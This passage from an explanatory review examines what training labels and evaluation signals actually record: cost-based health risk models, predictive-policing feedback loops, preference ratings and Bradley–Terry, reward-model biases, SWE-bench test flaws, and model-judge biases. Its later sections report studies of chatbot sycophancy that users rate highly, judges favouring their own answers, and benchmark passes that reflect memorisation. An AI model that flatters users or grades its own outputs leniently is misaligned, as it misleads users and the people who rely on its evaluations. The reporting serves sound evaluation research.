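| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
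|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at finding what its own label recorded, though not by a huge margin. But the proportion of people from one racial group nearly doubled from one label to another. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could reasonably have thought that the choice of label made little difference.

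Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

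The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect reference label for need. It depends on diagnoses, and people with poor access to care are less likely to get them, as the diabetes figures show. If Black patients missed more diagnoses, the study would have understated the gap. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are better evidence, and they show a gap in the same direction. The hospitals also assume that the sickest patients would benefit most from the program, an assumption Obermeyer and colleagues did not test.

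Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of these data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, to see what a developer could achieve without changing the label. Both of their models predicted future cost. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the enrolled patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every program size they tried. It also enrolled more Black patients.

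This supports the general idea with a target that isn't based on assumptions about crime. It isn't a clean test of the corollary, because the smaller model dropped 22 predictors at once and some of them may have been useful. Excluding predictors is also no substitute for a better label, since a hospital with records of chronic conditions can train on them directly. The exclusion rule is more useful to a developer who has too little data on the target to train a model but enough to compare two models.

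### Predictors with the same error as the label

Leaving neighborhood out of a risk tool does not remove the effect of policing, because prior arrests also depend on policing. In the simulation with β = 0, past and future arrests have a correlation of 0.224. Of this, 0.064 comes from the persistence of people's behavior and 0.16 from their living under the same level of policing in both periods. Even if past and future behavior were unrelated, prior arrests would still predict rearrest. So finding that prior arrests predict rearrest does not show how well they predict reoffending.

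Errors in the predictors can cause harm even when the outcome is recorded correctly. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows this with a model of two groups in which 3% of people will commit a violent offense. A tool checks each person for ten risk markers, such as prior arrests and pending charges, and flags anyone who has enough of them. People who will commit a violent offense have the same chance of having each marker in both groups. Among everyone else, the chance is 15% in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed one.

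In both groups, the tool flags 62.4% of the people who will be violent. Among those who won't be, it flags 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group. Among 10,000 people from each group, it correctly flags 187, but it raises 107 false alarms in the less policed group and about 1,436 in the more policed one. A flag is therefore right 64% of the time in the less policed group and about 11% of the time in the more policed one. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged. A higher cutoff for the more policed group would reduce false alarms but miss more of the people who will be violent.

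These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If more policing also gives violent people more markers, the tool identifies more of them and the gap narrows. Pollanen tried one such case, and the ratio of the two groups' precision fell from about six to about five.

Pollanen also checked the model against the Broward County COMPAS data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as White defendants on average, and 2.9 times the rate of false alarms for violence. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a cutoff far above the average will exaggerate almost any difference between groups, including one that reflects real differences in past behavior. And as in ProPublica's analysis, some people counted as false alarms may have reoffended without being arrested.

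### Predictions that change the next labels

In the examples so far, the model's predictions don't affect the labels. When a model directs police patrols, they may, because police can discover crimes only where they go. The model's predictions therefore affect the data it will learn from next.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. A city has two neighborhoods and one officer. Each morning the officer draws a ball from the urn, visits the neighborhood of that color and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that color. Each color's share of the balls is the system's estimate of that neighborhood's share of crime. The paper generously assumes that an officer who visits a neighborhood discovers crime at its true rate.

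If both neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, the urn should end up half and half, but the share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the neighborhood with the higher rate. This happens because the expected number of new balls of each color is proportional to the crime rate multiplied by the number of balls already there, so past decisions about where to send the officer affect the estimate of where crime occurs.

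Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. In a simulation of the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents, the top one should have received 56.7% of patrols based on those estimates, but it ended up with all of them.

Including crimes that residents report partly corrects the problem, because those reports come in from both neighborhoods wherever the officer goes. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the simulated system still settled on the wrong split, but their formula puts it at about 60%, a much smaller error than 100%. They assumed that residents report crimes at the true rate in both neighborhoods, which is unlikely for drug offenses.

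Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no change to the prediction software. If 90% of patrols go to one neighborhood, then before updating the model, the police discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other neighborhood. In the urn model, this makes the shares converge to the true ones. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial patrol system, in 300 simulated years. PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the right split with it.

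All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the correction deals only with how often police visit a place. If officers record a larger share of the offenses in one neighborhood than in the other, the filtered data will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues suspect that recidivism tools have a similar feedback problem because of selective labels. If a high score leads a judge to detain someone, no later label can show that the score was too high.

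## What does a human preference rating record?

A preference rating records which reply one person chose, or what score that person gave it, under particular instructions. Researchers often treat it as a record of what people value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

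### From the annotator's screen to the training data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Reply A gives the correct deadline in two sentences. Reply B fills a page with headings, tips and encouragement, but gets the deadline wrong. An annotator has to choose the better reply.

The annotator may not know the deadline and may have no time to look it up. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure encourages snap judgments, and that people asked a question have to answer even if they have no opinion. In surveys, adding a "don't know" option changes the results greatly. The instructions may not help much either. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that in 2022 OpenAI asked the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator who finds B more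 helpful but suspects that A is more truthful still has to pick one.

Suppose five people judge this pair and three of them pick B. A developer who goes by majority vote then saves the prompt with B marked "chosen" and A marked "rejected". A unanimous vote would produce the same entry. The entry also leaves out the annotators' reasons and the fact that nobody checked the deadline. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes this chosen/rejected format in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic published in 2022.

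### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1 and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

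The formula assumes that each reply has a single score that holds for every annotator, and that only the difference in scores affects the choice. The order in which the replies appear on the screen, for example, must not matter. Under the formula, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must also prefer A to C 88% of the time.

A single set of scores can't always represent a group's preferences. Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A-B-C, another ranks them B-C-A and a third ranks them C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score. The model's scores also don't distinguish disagreement from weak preference. If 60% of annotators always prefer short replies and 40% always prefer long ones, the fitted scores differ by 0.41 in favor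 of short replies. They would differ by the same amount if every annotator chose the short reply 60% of the time.

The formula fits the score to annotators' choices, whether or not those choices reflect quality. If most annotators pick B in the deposit example, the correct fit gives B the higher score despite its mistake. Whether that score is an error depends on what the developer wanted the ratings to measure.

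### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers rarely make explicit what a preference rating records, and distinguishes three possibilities. In one, the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. InstructGPT is a clear example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

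Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, such as whether a statement is true or what a community thinks. Anthropic's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Under the authority model, annotators have a right to decide how the system should behave, for instance because they are a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares these annotators to a small legislature.

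How far the same ratings are off depends on what they are meant to measure. Suppose a chatbot tells a user the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and 60 of 100 annotators call the reply harmful. Company policy forbids all advice on doses, so the designers would call it harmful too. But the dose is correct, and the reply would hurt nobody. In a survey of the general public, 45% would call it harmful.

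| Annotators' job | Target | Target value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The designers' own verdict | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Give evidence about a fact | Whether the reply does harm | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| Give evidence about public opinion | Share of the public who would call it harmful | 0.45 | +0.15 |

If the annotators have the authority to decide, their decision sets the target, so the gap between label and target is zero. A critic could still object that the wrong people voted. In this example, only 45% of the public would call the reply harmful, so a representative group would probably have decided the other way.

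Each gap needs a different remedy. To extend their own judgment, the designers should explain their policy better and check annotators' labels against their own. To learn whether the dose is safe, they should ask pharmacists. To learn what the public thinks, they need a more representative sample. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are all supposed to judge the same fact or apply the same company's policy, but a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

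Some of these models conflict when combined. A company that removes annotators who disagree with its staff cannot also claim that the rest represent the public. Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because some annotators will try to guess the company's policy while others apply their own standards. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree, and recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the appropriate model for each.

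### Does the annotator have a preference at all?

Knowing what a rating is meant to measure helps little if the annotator has no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and illustrate them with replies that the same person rated twice.

- A **non-attitude** is an answer with no preference behind it. One annotator gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 out of 100 on one occasion and 15 on another.
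- A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the rating process, such as careless reading. A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1.
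- A **genuine preference** is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled. A reply that agreed with a user's view of people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives the same answer later, when the wording changes, and when the two replies swap places. They also suggest comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. A basic version of the first check, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project, would cost about $250. None of these checks would catch an annotator who consistently misunderstands the question.

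Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because they were selected for their inconsistency. The broader estimates vary a lot with the pairs counted, from 20% of 683 similar pairs to 55% of 43,933. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. They attributed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other small talk to non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine a preference about such exchanges.

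In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). These are ratings of users' requests, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences between replies. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, which allows a check on whether wording affects ratings. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a near-identical request.

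### How much do inconsistent annotators matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports a weaker claim. They split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

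To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent annotators therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 prompts, comes close to 18.6%.

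Li and colleagues' measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and it doesn't use repeated items. But a language model wrote the prompts at eleven levels of harm, so a careful annotator should give very different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates every prompt about children at 95 would look consistent and have a high average. Some of the 13-point difference may therefore be between strict annotators and those who distinguish between levels of harm.

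Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably valid when one reply is clearly better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with practicing lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. A language model produced legal documents at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, and the lawyers compared them in pairs. Single choices matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But combining the choices, about 51 per task, produced rankings with an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, so most of the lawyers' errors must have canceled out. Yang and colleagues warn, however, that length and substance are hard to separate in these documents.

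A common defense of preference data draws on what economists call random utility. On this view, someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but object that it fails when there is no preference or when choices vary with something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the replies.

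Annotators who have no preference distort the ratings more when they share a habit, such as picking the longer reply, than when they guess. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference, and 80% of the rest choose A. If those without a preference guess, A still wins 68% of the votes, though its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If they all pick the longer reply and that is B, A wins only 48% of the votes. B then wrongly gets the higher score, and adding more annotators would only make that result more certain.

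### Length, formatting and confidence

The French government runs a website where members of the public compare chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that voters there may favor replies that are longer, more confident, faster to arrive or full of emojis, and that some voters may not read both replies carefully. The paper lists these as likely influences but does not measure them, so it is weak evidence that confidence in particular affects votes.

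The evidence that human raters favor longer or more formatted replies is mixed. In HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra found that chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a preference for longer replies in its English-language ratings. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared replies in plain prose with replies that used headings, bullets and bold type. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, but with only 60 verdicts the margin of error is about 13 points. Most of the language models that judged the same pairs favored formatting much more strongly.

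The largest recent study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), collected 26,804 choices between pairs of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure. The study then fitted three separate models to predict the choices. The model based on differences in length, clarity and completeness did slightly better than the one based on differences in harmlessness and accuracy. The third model, based on whether an answer refused the request or referred the patient to someone else, explained almost nothing.

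Not all of this is error. A doctor has good reason to want a clear and complete answer, and Elhassan and colleagues count both qualities as surface features, along with length. However, the data may overstate how closely preference matches safety. Raters tend to give high marks on every criterion to work they already like, so a clinician who preferred an answer may also have scored it as safer than it was.

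Elhassan and colleagues also ranked the models by preference. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS came first, although 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, the highest share in the table. Llama 3.3 came second to last, although only 6.8% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. This comparison is less informative than the comparison of paired answers, because the models did not all answer the same cases, and some had to interpret images of heart traces.

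### Agreement with the user

The best evidence that people like replies that serve them badly concerns sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments to see how sycophancy affects users.

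In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a conflict taken from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the person's behavior. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how participants who got sycophantic replies differed from the rest.

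| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the difference in rated quality was about 9%. A warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect seems to come from the agreement itself.

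The live chat is the more realistic test, but nobody established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that sycophancy misleads people because they come with an independent verdict. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, and none checked whether anyone apologized. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the results apply more directly to ratings of single replies than to choices between two.

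Feedback from real users shows the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and used other Claude models to flag those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the chatbot validated what the user already thought. Users gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to the average one. These results support few conclusions about any single conversation, because users choose when to leave feedback and a model assigned the flags.

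Human preference ratings may be quite accurate as a measure of what users enjoy, but as a measure of good advice they are too high for sycophantic replies.

### What the reward model adds

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that this starting point affects the scores it gives.

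One study examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then used word lists validated by psychologists to compare how the models ranked two groups of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

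The base models had the same tendencies before any preference training. In 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, Llama always leaned more toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love".

To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank for about the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others with that much data. Another pair of reward models still had a large difference after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

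Both reward models were trained on the same annotator choices, so those choices cannot explain why the models disagree. At least one model's scores must reflect something the annotators did not express. A likely reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the pairs in the data, and few of those pairs involve a choice between freedom and love. Where the data contain few relevant comparisons, the base model's tendencies remain.

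Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, so it does not show how much the base model changes the scores of ordinary replies. Some of the same researchers had earlier found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens (words or parts of words). But the ten reward models all ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better of two replies, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the difference.

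## What do tests, model judges and rubrics record?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers use automatic graders such as test suites, model judges and rubrics for much of the scoring. All three accept some bad outputs and reject some good ones, even when the model being graded was not trained on their scores.

### Tests that pass code no one would merge

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and writes a change to fix the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, and the change has to pass all of them. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

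These tests show only what the program does on the inputs they contain. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept ("merge"), also care about what it does on other inputs and whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what wrote each change. The main analysis used only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted every change that failed them as a rejection.

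The merge rate averaged 35 percentage points below the pass rate. Some of that difference comes from reviewers' inconsistency, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to about 24 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

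Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones, and that they never accept a bad one. It also assumes that they judged the human-written changes fairly. If they recognized some of those changes as code already in the project, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the problem. A rejection for style counts as an error by the tests only if the target is code that a project would accept, rather than code that resolves the issue. METR therefore tried a looser criterion, counting any change a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met it, but the gap for the AI-written ones was about the same.

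METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after review, so the study doesn't show that the models can't write mergeable code. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems. METR doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Its evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly than test scores is weak, and mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available when released. The study covers 95 of the 500 problems, and the gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

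### Tests that reject correct code

METR's study provides little evidence about the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests, based partly on a check of 27 issues in which the tests had rejected a valid change for only one. With so few issues, the true share could be close to a fifth, and METR didn't choose the issues at random.

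OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for this error directly. It examined the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The audit concentrated on problems where flaws were likely, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

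The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one way of writing the fix. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution fails if it gives its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

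A model can still pass such tests if it was trained on the original fix, and the pass then partly reflects its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

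OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per problem judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher. The forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the figures are compatible.

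Some of these problems were broken because their tests were too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found this flaw in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. The best models pass 80.3% of the problems, so at least 8% of the benchmark must be broken problems that they pass.

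METR and OpenAI found opposite errors largely because they looked in opposite places. A review of changes that passed can find only tests that are too lenient, and problems that models keep failing are where tests that are too strict will turn up. The same test suite can be both. Its sensitivity is the share of good changes that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad changes that it rejects. Suppose a suite has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, and three models use it:

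| Model's changes that are good | Good and accepted | Bad and accepted | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 24% | 40% | +0.20 |
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 72% | 3% | 75% | −0.15 |

The suite's scores are too high for the weakest model and too low for the strongest, which shrinks the difference between them from 70 points to 35. The suite's error on one model therefore may not apply to a better one, even if the tests haven't changed.

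### Position, length and tone

A model judge reads the prompt, the output and sometimes a reference answer. Without tools, it can't run code, look up a fact or find out whether advice worked. It usually scores one answer or picks the better of two. Researchers have found many irrelevant features that affect its choice.

The best-known bias in model judges comes from the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. Some verdicts change when a judge sees the same prompt again, so they subtracted those changes. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts for each of five judges released in 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Position bias remains in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option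 without writing text. For one of them, swapping the answers changed 24 of 100 verdicts.

Length has a less consistent effect. In *Judging the Judges*, five models compared 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that added no new facts. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the extra text completed a cut-off answer, all five models chose the longer version at least 88% of the time.

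The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested tend to penalize padding. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, which meant at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. The test was adapted from a benchmark that padded only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding gets those pairs right, so the original benchmark would have missed this bias.

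The 2026 judges were also at least as sensitive as the older ones to emotional language and citations. On questions with a definite answer, they chose the better response 94–98% of the time with the original responses, and 77–84% of the time after padding or an emotional rewrite. Some of this drop may not be error. Both responses were correct and differed only in clarity, and rewriting the better one in an angry or fearful tone may have made it less clear. No human rated the rewritten versions. The citations were invented, so a judge may have been correct to mark an answer down for including one.

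### Do judges favor their own answers?

Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference, where the judge prefers its own answer even though that answer is worse.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for harmful self-preference in programming problems. They asked judges whether a program would pass each of a set of tests, and counted how often a judge said it would pass a test it had failed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. For the two Claude judges, the ratio was below 2. GPT-5 correctly predicted 97% of all the test results, so its ratio is high partly because it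 rarely made this mistake with other models' programs.

Question difficulty could explain much of this without favoritism. A model's wrong answers come mostly from questions it finds hard, and it probably judges answers to those questions poorly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by reproducing four earlier studies with an extra control. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how likely the judge was to choose it over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose that answer, it isn't favoring itself.

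On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, one small Llama model gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Some self-preference remained, including 22.9 of the original 43.5 points for a Gemma model on general requests.

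Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty more roughly, by sorting the programs into four groups according to how many mistakes all 12 judges made about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Self-preference therefore seems to be real for some judges, but much smaller than the early studies suggested.

Wrong answers get through in either case, so the distinction makes little difference to the size of the gap, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can deal with favoritism by using a judge from another company, but that won't help if the same questions are hard for both models.

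### Agreement with raters and agreement with the target

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people. They often compare it with the pooled verdict of several raters, which can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two agree 68% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with their majority verdict 74% of the time, so it appears to outperform a human rater although it is no more accurate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that pooled labels often have this effect when human raters disagree.

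High agreement can also hide errors on a particular kind of answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges marked answers to riddles from many cultures. Their agreement with native speakers was 0.79–0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), close to the speakers' agreement with each other. But individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would have caught only some of them.

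Agreement rates don't show the direction of the errors either. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and it agreed with the human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%:

| Share of all answers | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
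| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly failed 15% of the answers that the raters accepted. It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the raters.

In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a model judge scored the correctness of a university chatbot's answers higher than people did. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average was 1.44 and people's was 1.24, which is a gap of +0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can correct for errors like this if they have enough trusted labels to estimate them.

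A change that improves agreement with people can make a judge less accurate. *Judging the Judges* tried a method that asks the judge for step-by-step reasoning, shows it the answers in both orders and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, this raised agreement with human preferences on one benchmark from 65.0% to 69.5%. On a second benchmark, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. The tie rule probably caused the drop, because it discards correct verdicts when one answer is always better.

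Because users tend to prefer sycophantic replies, a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would prefer them too.

### How a rubric becomes a score

With a rubric, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual one:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, so an output loses points by meeting them. Take the question about how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Reply A gives the correct deadline and nothing else, reply B gives the wrong deadline and a page of tips, and reply C is new:

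| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking the landlord in writing | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what to do if the landlord refuses | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −5 | No | No | No |
| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% | 20/20 = 100% |

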